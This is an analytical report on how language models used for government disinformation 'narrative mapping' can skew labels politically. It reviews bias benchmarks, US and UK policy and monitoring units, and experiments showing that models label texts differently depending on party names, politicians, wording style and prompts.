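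The developers prefer to test open-ended answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as its own. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That estimate is of little use for judging narrative mapping, because almost every text in a narrative collection is political, unlike most ChatGPT conversations.

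Anthropic tested whether models give equally thorough help with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, using its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Graders from different companies mostly agreed with each other, but the test covers mainly American politics, and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", so good scores also had commercial value.

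Newer models score slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The improvement came from writing humorous political stories and persuasive arguments, which a labelling system doesn't do.

### From opinions to labels

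The main objection to the critics' case is that all these tests measure what a model writes when somebody asks for an opinion, an argument or a summary. In narrative mapping, the model instead judges whether another person's text makes a particular claim. A committed socialist can recognise a free-market argument, and a left-leaning model might do the same.

Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political roles, from Marxist to free-market, and then had them label hate speech and judge whether texts were positive or negative about a topic. In the hate-speech task, the role mattered less than the size of the model or the group that the text attacked. They conclude that the effect of a political role depends on the task and the data, and can't be predicted from a model's position on the political compass. An assigned role pushes a model harder than its default lean does, so the lean alone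 may have an even smaller effect. But errors that depend on which group is attacked can be unfair even without any ideology behind them.

The objection is strongest when the codebook defines a label by what the text says, and much weaker for labels that call for judgement, such as "Downplaying climate change". Direct experiments on labelling, unlike questionnaires, can settle how much this matters.

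Critics also doubt that human checks will catch a slant. In *Media Bias Detector*, an earlier paper on the University of Pennsylvania's news-labelling system, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) name political bias in the model as a possible limitation. They had annotators judge whether GPT's answers were sound, without first labelling the articles themselves. They chose this method for a fair reason, which is that reasonable people disagree about an article's lean. But if a model rates every article slightly too Republican, each rating will look reasonable to the annotator. Haider and colleagues later used a better test, in which people labelled articles independently. In a survey of 150 news consumers, Wang and colleagues found that trust in the labels rose when people learned that humans monitor them, so an official might be similarly reassured by a check that could not detect the slant.

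### Slant as a product defect

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets rules on political slant in the language models that US agencies buy. The order cites, among other examples, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. It tells agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

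The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It kept both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If the use requires it, they may also ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the requirements into their procurement policies. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, may have to pay the cost of removing the model. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

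These rules would not cover some narrative mapping. OMB exempts national security systems, which could include an intelligence service's propaganda monitor, though it encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. The requirements also do not bind an agency that obtains a model under a free open-source licence. OMB says only that the agency should check the model before use.

The Department of Energy applies the policy through a clause for new contracts, set out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May. Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, recheck the system every year and give advance notice of changes that could affect its neutrality. The department can withhold payment if a contractor does not fix a problem. OMB's text forbids developers to build in partisan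 judgments "intentionally", so an unplanned lean from the training texts may not break that rule. The department's clause requires that the system's default behaviour not systematically favour any party or viewpoint, whatever the cause. However, the clause does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

Defenders can argue that this is a modest policy. The executive order leaves the private market largely alone and lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their system prompts. Axios observed in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that OMB's guidance resembles the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts more than a campaign against "wokeness". An evaluator of a narrative-mapping system would also want to see the tests and notices of changes that vendors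 must give the agency, but OMB does not require the agency to publish them.

Critics object to neutrality as a goal. Metaxa and Engler argue that misinformation is more common on the political right, and cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If they are right, neutrality and truthfulness can conflict. Conservatives would answer that the people who decide what counts as misinformation have political views too. A narrative map that shows more false claims on one side does not by itself prove a slant. An evaluator would have to compare the model's error rates on each side.

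Another worry is who judges compliance with the order. According to Axios, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advises vendors to study the new clauses to reduce the risk of losing contracts. A vendor that depends on federal customers has a reason to avoid outputs the administration dislikes, even if they are accurate.

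For narrative mapping, the most important limit is an exception in the neutrality principle, which lets developers build in partisan judgments if these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The exception makes sense for ordinary use, since a speechwriter or historian may need a text written from one point of view. But when an agency maps narratives, the agency is the user, and its prompt contains the codebook. If an official instructs the model to label all criticism of a policy as hostile propaganda, the official has prompted the judgment, and the vendor appears to have broken no rule. The truth-seeking principle helps little, because a model that correctly applies a slanted definition has given an accurate answer.

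The Department of Energy kept the exception, requiring neutrality "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". Anthropic likewise lets customers who build software on Claude configure the model to reflect their own values. Such instructions can have a much larger effect than the default lean that the rules address. Debevc and colleagues told the Gemma model that had scored −2.73 to answer as a free-market advocate, and its score rose to +6.94. When they told it to answer as a Marxist, its score fell to −7.42. Government staff have already used prompts to sort material by political content. In 2025 they asked ChatGPT which humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion. An agency could buy a model that passes every bias test and then give it a codebook that defines only the opposition's arguments as propaganda.

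## The case that the state's categories are the problem

Some critics would object to narrative mapping even if the model had no slant. Suppose a ministry collects 1,000 newspaper articles about immigration, of which 300 argue that immigrants endanger the country's security, 300 argue that immigrants will pay its pensions, and 400 argue neither. The ministry's codebook lists only the security argument. A perfect model labels exactly those 300 articles, so it has an accuracy of 100% and a kappa of 1. The minister's chart then shows only the security argument, which a party that campaigns for tighter borders also makes in its speeches. If the codebook listed only the pensions argument, the model would score just as well, but the chart would show only the other side of the debate.

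Scoring the model cannot reveal bias in the state's categories, because human coders use the same codebook to produce the reference labels. Before the coders start, officials have decided which narratives to list, which governments and groups to treat as hostile, and how closely a citizen's opinion must resemble a hostile message to get the same label. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, argues in *Ministry of Truth* that people in a democracy should be able to criticise the government without officials logging what they say in reports.

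### Whose perspective a codebook reflects

Nikolaidis and colleagues concede that the *PolyNarrative* codebook has a Western slant, which comes from its analysts' backgrounds. An analyst in Delhi or Pretoria might have started with the war's effect on food and fuel prices in poorer countries, and might have treated "The West applies international law selectively" as an ordinary position in a debate. Under the codebook, that statement would probably be classed as "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy".

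A wider range of analysts would help, but only partly. Even the more balanced list for diplomats' tweets, which covers four powers, has no label for Turkey's or India's self-praise. Ministers, unlike a university team, may also gain if the map makes their opponents look like a foreign mouthpiece.

### Three faults in a list

A codebook is likely to list some true claims as disinformation when officials choose claims for the harm they might do and nobody checks their accuracy. Big Brother Watch says that during the pandemic a British counter-misinformation unit pressed the health department to attack newspapers over articles analysing Covid-19 modelling, because the unit feared the articles would weaken compliance with restrictions. Accurate articles can also weaken compliance. A fact-checker could identify a true claim before it was added to the codebook.

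Fact-checking does not help when officials list a lawful opinion because a foreign state also voices it. The Kremlin says that NATO should not have expanded eastwards. George Kennan, the American diplomat who shaped the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, said the same in 1997. Such overlaps are common because propagandists look for arguments that already have supporters in the target country. The label "pro-Kremlin" can be quite misleading about the people who hold such an opinion, even when it is accurate about who benefits from it.

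Finally, a list can omit an actor. A reader who sees a chart with lines for only Russia and China may conclude that nobody else interferes. According to Martin's *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (2026), a news report, a private Israeli firm has begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems, as have actors linked to Iran and China. A list of hostile states would omit the firm. The map also omits the government that draws it, though ministers make misleading claims too.

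### Two lists that people compiled

These faults are older than language models. The EU's disinformation database, EUvsDisinfo, listed articles from the Dutch regional newspaper *De Gelderlander* and the Dutch websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. The outlets went to court in early 2018 and dropped the case after the EU withdrew the entries that March. The lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to press for the closure of EUvsDisinfo, but it still operates.

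The analysts' mistake came from how they defined a case. An article qualified if its content matched a false or distorted pro-Kremlin message, whether or not its publisher had any link to Russia. A disclaimer on the site explained this, but it did little to reassure editors whose newspapers appeared in a public catalogue of disinformation. A rule based on content also makes it easy to confuse an article that reports a claim with one that makes it. Deleting three entries corrected the listings but did not change the rule.

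The problem with Hamilton 68 was how actors were labeled. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, launched this public dashboard in August 2017. It showed which hashtags and links were popular among some 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance associated with Russian influence operations but did not name. Journalists often reported the results as the work of "Russian bots", including when the accounts promoted a hashtag popular with American conservatives.

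Twitter's staff reconstructed the list of accounts tracked by the Hamilton 68 dashboard and found 644, of which only 36 had been registered in Russia. Many of the others belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, complained internally that the dashboard presented legitimate right-leaning users as Russian bots. The journalist Matt Taibbi made this public in January 2023 by publishing the internal messages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran the dashboard, replied that it had never described all the accounts as bots or as Russian-controlled, and that the press had misread the dashboard. In 2019 it had replaced Hamilton 68 with a version that follows only accounts openly tied to governments or state media.

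A think tank ran Hamilton 68, but a government could easily make the same error. The dashboard may have counted every hashtag correctly, but if it tracked the wrong accounts, more accurate counting would only have given a more precise picture of what some conservative Americans were discussing.

### The British unit

Britain has the best documented case of a government that set out to track disinformation and ended up with reports on its critics. The Counter Disinformation Unit dates from 2019 and took on false information about the coronavirus in March 2020. Its staff searched public posts and referred some to the platforms. The government later renamed it the National Security Online Information Team. Other bodies did similar work, including the Rapid Response Unit, which the government closed in August 2022.

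Big Brother Watch pieced together the units' output from documents and from subject access requests, by which people can demand the data an organisation holds about them. Its findings include these:

- Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, appeared in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a liar.
- Officials analysed comments critical of the government by Keir Starmer, later prime minister, by two Conservative MPs, and by journalists and academics.
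- "Vaccine hesitancy reports" included MPs and journalists who opposed vaccine passports, which is not the same as opposing vaccines.
- Soldiers of the Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, collected British citizens' tweets about Covid-19 and passed them to central government.

The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, reprinted a *Telegraph* article in *Labour will use AI to snoop on "concerning" social media* (Attenborough, 2025). The article reports that the unit identified Alex de Figueiredo of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine as a potential source of misinformation for asking whether all children needed a Covid-19 vaccine. The unit also monitored Carl Heneghan, an Oxford epidemiologist who had advised Johnson, and Molly Kingsley, who campaigned to keep schools open.

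Both groups want the unit closed or curbed, and some of this evidence does not support their word "censorship". An entry in a report shows that officials thought a post belonged in a file on disinformation, but not that they had it removed. Calling a politician a liar is a political judgement, and whether healthy children needed the vaccine was a question for medical debate. People made these classifications, so replacing those people with a more accurate model would have produced the same files faster.

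The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the unit from 2023, responded to Big Brother Watch's report in Parliament. It said that the unit monitored narratives and trends, not individuals, though the content it reviewed might incidentally include names and account handles. It said that the unit could refer posts that might break a platform's terms of service to the platform, which decided what to do, and that the unit took no action on content from journalists or politicians. This last assurance would have covered Lucas but not de Figueiredo, Heneghan or Kingsley. It also applies only to action on content, while most of the complaint is about the unit's reports.

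The renaming has not ended the dispute. In August 2025 *The Telegraph* reported that a government unit had monitored criticism of "two-tier policing", the claim that police treat some groups more leniently than others, and Conservative politicians demanded an investigation. Yet Big Brother Watch says the unit's "censorship" fell by 95% after its campaign began in 2023. Outsiders cannot check the present level. In April 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, how many posts the unit had flagged in the past year and how many the platforms had removed (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan declined to answer, so as not to reveal the team's capacity to hostile actors. The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, said this made it difficult to hold him to account.

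### The platform

DSIT's privacy notice *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023) describes the software behind much of this work. The platform, then a prototype, analyses public posts so that analysts can identify and monitor "disinformation narratives", see which techniques amplify them and spot attempts at manipulation. DSIT says it tries to remove personal data, but that the posts may incidentally reveal political opinions. It usually keeps such data for no more than three months, and exceptionally for up to two years. Other departments generally receive aggregated findings. DSIT also says it does not use the data for profiling or automated decisions.

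The notice names no language model. The public record does not show whether the platform uses one, because DSIT has withheld the documents most likely to explain how it works. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists 13 documents. The department released four in full and seven in part, and withheld the "Discovery Report" and "Product Operating Model" entirely. The released papers concern contracts with Faculty, an AI firm; NewsWhip, a media-monitoring firm; and Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that evaluated the project.

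DSIT argued that details of the platform's capabilities would help hostile actors refine their methods, and that officials need some privacy to discuss policy frankly. It refused to confirm or deny whether it held anything else. The first argument is reasonable for detection thresholds, since someone who knows the limit can stay just below it, but it is weaker for a list of narratives. A Russian propagandist would learn little from finding out that Britain tracks claims about the war in Ukraine, but a British citizen could learn whether officials had listed a lawful opinion.

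Big Brother Watch obtained further, heavily redacted papers, which *The Telegraph* quoted in February 2025. Most of the attention went to a sentence in a project summary describing the platform as currently focused on national security but with the "ability to be pivoted to focus on any priority area". According to the article that Attenborough reprinted, DSIT had given Faculty a £2.3 million contract for software that could search for foreign interference, detect deepfakes and "analyse social media narratives". Spending since 2021 on the platform and other disinformation projects came to more than £5.3 million. Those projects had already covered coronavirus and climate misinformation, so the subject had changed before.

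The government replied that the tool looks only for posts that threaten national security or public safety, and that testing was concentrating on foreign influence in elections. This reply doesn't address how officials could use the tool, which is the subject of the disputed sentence. Almost any software for reading text could be applied to a new subject, so the sentence is not evidence of a plan to monitor the opposition. But language models make the change much easier, because one official can describe a new narrative in a paragraph and have results the same day.

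In January 2026 the platform was still in development. Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), that Faculty was writing the platform's software and that another contractor, the Global Strategy Network, was monitoring narratives about risks to public safety or national security. The Foreign Office also uses AI-enhanced tools to follow "false narratives" in several languages, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 report, *Disinformation diplomacy*.

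The platform's future is unclear. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister in 2026. DSIT's policy work on online information passed to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, according to *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. The culture department's predecessor began building the platform. On 22 September Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. The centre may absorb the existing units' work.

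### A narrative of decline

Burnham's announcement repeated one of the faults. According to Martin, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the Kremlin was "creating a narrative of decline" in Britain, and that the country had given too much ground to people who promote a "negative, corrosive narrative" about it. Opposition parties in most democracies say that their country is in decline, so a codebook that included that narrative would apply to many of their speeches.

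Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, accepts that Russian troll farms are a threat but expects the centre to drift towards domestic speech, as the 77th Brigade did after the public heard that its work was directed abroad. Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, has said the government is not interested in policing domestic dissent. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, defends the centre and calls the censorship charge baseless, but says Burnham should have explained in his speech what the centre will not do and should not have singled out Russia's amplification of right-wing narratives. Nina Jankowicz led a US government disinformation board that closed in 2022 after similar accusations.

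The Foreign Affairs Committee ran into the same difficulty in *Disinformation diplomacy*. One of its examples of a potential foreign campaign is the growth in Reddit posts calling London "dangerous" or "lawless", from 874 in 2008 to 258,444 in 2024. The report says that AI seems to have generated some of the accounts but that it is unclear who is behind them. Reddit grew a great deal in those years, so the raw count means little, although a chart in the report also shows the proportion of such posts rising over four years. Londoners also complain about crime without foreign prompting, so an analyst who labelled all 258,444 posts as one hostile narrative would include an unknown number of ordinary complaints.

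### The reply

Defenders of narrative mapping can point to several safeguards, the simplest of which is to publish the codebook, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did. Earlier cases suggest that openness works. EUvsDisinfo publishes its entries, so the Dutch editors could find theirs and have them removed. The Alliance for Securing Democracy kept its list of accounts secret, and the public did not learn what was on it for more than five years. In Britain, people discovered the reports about themselves only by demanding their data. Publication does not make a list fair, but it lets people outside the ministry notice when the list includes a true claim or a lawful opinion, or leaves out an actor.

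Another safeguard is to confine the work to foreign actors. France's Viginum, the agency that watches for foreign digital interference, does not investigate domestic actors or decide whether individual claims are true. By contrast, Narayan told the committee that DSIT looks at the effects of disinformation on British audiences "agnostic of actors", and that its operational team acts on threats to public safety or national security. When asked for the team's statutory basis, Narayan named no statute in a written answer, *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), and said that ministers keep its remit under review. The Foreign Affairs Committee wants a new national centre to have a legal basis and parliamentary oversight.

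A rule that covers only foreign actors depends on good evidence that an actor is foreign. The EEAS could not attribute most of the incidents it recorded in 2025, and Martin quotes Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at RUSI, on how hard it is to prove foreign orchestration under Britain's foreign interference offence. RUSI cites a government review that calls the division between domestic and foreign "almost completely irrelevant". An agency will miss campaigns if it waits for proof that they are foreign, and will end up judging citizens if it doesn't.

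Defenders therefore put most weight on judging behaviour instead of opinions. Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group, argues that agencies should look for fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification, which platforms can remove whatever the accounts are saying. In an example from *Disinformation diplomacy*, more than 1,300 X accounts posed as young supporters of Scottish independence and drew more than 224 million views. Many fell silent during an internet blackout in Iran, and some briefly praised Iran's supreme leader before returning to Scottish politics. Exposing them did not require a label for the narrative "Scotland should be independent", and such a label would also have covered the governing party in Edinburgh and hundreds of thousands of real voters.

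This answers much of the critics' case, since an agency that looks only at behaviour has no reason to list opinions. But some behaviour is hard to classify. Telegram groups coached Romanians to game TikTok's algorithm for Călin Georgescu, a presidential candidate in 2024, and Alliance4Europe counts this as manipulation. Parties everywhere also coordinate real supporters to post the same message at an agreed hour. An agency that looks only at behaviour can also overlook an actor. Sweden's agency is allowed to examine only foreign behaviour, and the country's central bank was the first to spot one recent network of AI-run accounts for hire.

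Many agencies will still want to know what a fake network is promoting, so they will still need a codebook, and it matters a great deal when they apply it. If analysts first find the network and then describe its messages, the labels apply to accounts already shown to be deceptive. If they then search the whole press for the same messages, they also pick up everyone who agrees with those messages. The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish other people's material, shows how wide that search could be. Alliance4Europe found that it published 4,299 articles in 17 languages about the French protests of October 2026, which began over French grievances. Nine in ten were copies that appeared within five minutes of the original. An analyst who listed the network's narratives and searched French newspapers for them would mostly find the journalists whose work it had copied and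 the protesters they had quoted.

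## Do models label left and right differently?

The most direct test is to take a text, change only the party or politician named in it, and see whether the model's label changes. Researchers have run at least two such swap tests on language models. One reused an experiment that a team in Vienna had run on people, so the models can be compared with people.

### Changing the party

In 2018 Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed all party names, then randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Coders rated each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They rated statements as more positive when they were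 attributed to the Greens, and more negative when they were attributed to the FPÖ. The names of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) made no difference.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on the same statements with the same instructions. Each model labelled every statement with no party named, then with each of the four parties named, and the researchers repeated the whole run ten times. The table shows, in percentage points, how naming a party changed the chance of each label across the four models.

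| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The ÖVP's name had a smaller effect, towards "negative". So the models, unlike the people, also reacted to the two centrist parties.

These averages include many statements that are too clear for a party name to matter. For a typical statement, which the models would mostly have called neutral, adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 45.6 percentage points, compared with 22 for the human coders.

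*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, shows that the models rigidly applied what they had learned about the parties. When statements carried the SPÖ's name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed their neutral labels in both directions at similar rates, as people do when they are unsure. Telling the models to disregard the party did not remove the effect. GPT-4o also agreed with the human coders much less on statements with the FPÖ's name (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37) than on those with the SPÖ's (0.68).

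The effect depended on the subject. When the researchers attached the same party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, they found no systematic difference between parties. Testing a model on road maintenance would therefore be a poor way to find out how it handles immigration.

In this experiment, the models labelled sentences as if each party was saying what it usually says, rather than simply favouring the left. "Positive" here means in favour of immigration, not favourable to the party. In narrative mapping, a vague sentence from the FPÖ might get the label "Immigrants are a danger to our security" while the same sentence from the Greens got no label. The map would then make the FPÖ look more uniform than it is and miss Greens who want stricter rules.

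Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that the party's name can also make a label more accurate. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably does mean different things from different parties, so the name is useful to an analyst who wants to know what a party meant. But using it is a problem if the chart is supposed to show which claims appear in the texts, because the model has then added a claim that the writer did not make.

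### Changing the politician

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, from the far left to the far right, into each of 450 sentences from European news outlets. A third of the sentences were positive about the person named, a third negative and a third neutral. Seven models then judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about that person, in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing nearly 25 million labels.

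A model that judged only the wording would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. The researchers measured the variation with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of names that received a given label, and the sum runs over the three labels. If every name gets "positive", H is 0. If half the names get "positive" and half "neutral", H is 1 when the logarithm has base 2. The average H over all 450 sentences was above 0 for every model in every language.

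Overall, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. This is harder to excuse than the Austrian result, because a sentence that praises someone for helping to end a conflict should get the same label no matter who that person is.

The larger models were more biased than the smaller ones from the same family. In Arabic, for example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed a significant negative bias against far-right politicians, but the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The researchers suggest that larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training texts, which would include the tone the press usually takes toward each politician.

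They also tested a remedy, replacing each politician's name with a fictional one that suggested the same gender, birth year and country. The differences between political camps largely disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. Small differences remained, such as lower scores for Russian and other non-Western names. An agency could also replace names before labelling and restore them afterwards.

### What a swap can and cannot show

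A swap isolates bias because the two versions of a text differ only in the political side they are attributed to. Any difference in how a model labels them can't be due to one side writing worse things.

Real texts from left and right differ in much more than names. A model could ignore every party name and still label the phrase "protect our borders" as hostile propaganda. It would give the same wrong label to every version of the sentence, so a test that only swaps names would find no bias. Swaps can also produce texts that hardly exist, such as a Green manifesto calling for faster deportations, and a model's behaviour on those may not matter much in practice. Elbouanani and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, such as those that call somebody the US president.

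The swap tests also measure how models react to what they have learned about parties, which is separate from their own political lean. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) comes closer to testing the lean. It gave models left-wing and right-wing personas and had them detect hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, the small Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts, whichever side the posts attacked. The larger Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B were more sensitive to hate speech against the side that matched their persona. Debevc and colleagues found a weaker effect of political roles in a similar task. Still, the persona results show that a political instruction in a prompt can affect labels that are supposed to be neutral.

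### Caution and overreaction in small models

*Two Wrongs, No Right*, the source of the abortion results for Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, also tested them on hate speech, offensive language, sentiment, emotion and irony. Including abortion, the three models, six tasks and four versions of the prompt made 72 combinations. All three models are small, with 7 billion parameters each. They made opposite errors on the two tasks with a harmful label. The table gives the results for the plainest prompt.

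| Task | Model | Harmful tweets labelled harmless | Harmless tweets labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr avoided labelling tweets offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless tweets hate speech. Human annotators labelled 43% of the sample hate speech, compared with 75.2% for Mistral and 70.6% for Qwen. Zephyr's rate was also exactly 43%, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

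The tests do not record the politics of the people who wrote the tweets, so they cannot show partisan skew directly, but they do show how it could arise. A false alarm rate of 60% would most affect whichever side discusses the topics and uses the words that trigger false alarms. That could be the right in a debate about immigration or the left in a debate about the police.

No prompt stopped the three models from understating opposition to abortion. When *Two Wrongs, No Right* added instructions about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, as a government agency might well do, Mistral's share of "against" labels fell by 6.8 percentage points and Zephyr's by 2.9, which took both further from the human coders' figure. Qwen's rose by 2.2 points. Telling the models to act only as a labelling function did not fix the problem either. If models soften strong positions like this in general, a narrative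 map would make a campaign with a clear demand look more hesitant than it is.

### One newspaper, three political leanings

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, tested how three language models label ordinary news articles as left, centre or right. They used about 22,000 articles about the war in Ukraine and the conflict between Israel and Hamas, which the BBC and *The Guardian* published between 2020 and 2024, before and during each war. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and a version of BERT, an older type of language model, trained specifically to recognise political bias. The prompt for Gemini and DeepSeek did not define the three labels. The table shows the results for articles about Israel and Hamas after the war began in October 2023.

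| Classifier | *Guardian*: left / centre / right | BBC: left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.3% / 21.2% / 45.5% | 11.6% / 42.2% / 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6% / 20.0% / 11.4% | 49.0% / 34.5% / 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.9% / 62.2% / 4.9% | 11.5% / 83.9% / 4.5% |

DeepSeek labelled most *Guardian* articles left-wing, Gemini labelled most of them centrist, and BERT labelled more of them right-wing than left-wing. Some labels are odd. For example, BERT and DeepSeek both gave the label "left" to a *Guardian* arts feature about a photograph of a Russian Sami person smoking fish.

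All three classifiers placed *The Guardian* to the left of the BBC in both conflicts. They were therefore useful for comparing the two outlets, but not for deciding how far either stood from the centre. They also gave different results for change over time, which a ministry using only one of them would not have noticed. After the war in Gaza began, *The Guardian* moved to the right by BERT's labels and to the left by DeepSeek's. Chandra and colleagues conclude that coverage shifted left after the wars broke out, but this fits DeepSeek's labels much better than BERT's.

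No human coder checked the labels, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison cannot show which classifier was closest to the truth. "Left" and "right" also fit war reports poorly. A codebook of specific claims would probably reduce disagreement between the models, because the labels would no longer depend on each model's own definitions.

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) did use human labels, and a newer model, on about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine from the first months of the same war. Three researchers labelled each text as biased against Israel, biased against Palestine, unbiased or one of four other options. GPT-5's agreement with those labels was only 0.338 (kappa) when the prompt had no definitions, and higher when it included them. The models relied mostly on how positive or negative the words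 about each side were, whereas people considered the framing of the whole text. The models also had trouble separating a quotation from the writer's own view, so a newspaper that quotes a politician in order to criticise them could be given the politician's label.

### Emotion and authority

A model can also disadvantage some political groups because of the style of their texts, even when no party is named. *EU DisinfoTest* (Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models to decide whether short narratives were credible or disinformation. The false narratives came from a report by EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, on those circulating in 20 European countries. For each one, the team had an AI tool write a credible counter-narrative from a reliable source. GPT-4 then rewrote 150 narratives of each kind in three ways, using an emotional appeal, a logical argument or an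 appeal to authority. Two experts had to approve every text, and the team discarded about 56% of what the AI tools produced, leaving 1,344 texts. The table gives the average error rates of the eight models.

| Version of the text | Credible texts called disinformation | Disinformation called credible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9% | 5% |
| Emotional appeal | 31% | 3% |
| Logical argument | 14% | 20% |
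| Appeal to authority | 8% | 32% |

Emotional wording more than tripled the share of credible texts that the models rejected. The models also accepted about a third of the disinformation that used authoritative wording. The effects varied widely by model. GPT-4o, the best model overall, wrongly rejected 14% of the credible emotional texts, compared with 55% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the disinformation that cited authorities, and Mixtral accepted 73%.

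Suppose a new protest party writes, "They are letting our hospital die and nobody in the capital cares," and the health ministry writes, "According to the expert commission, the reorganisation will improve care." Based on these results, a model would rate the first as more suspicious and the second as more trustworthy, regardless of which is true. Established parties and governments can quote their own experts, while new movements are often angry and have few experts to quote. Replacing names with fictional ones would not help, because neither sentence names a party.

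The models were also weakest on distrust of institutions and distrust of the media, two subjects that matter a lot to outsider movements. Their average F1 scores on these were 0.64 and 0.53, compared with 0.86 for narratives about migration. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 81 and 100 texts on the two subjects.

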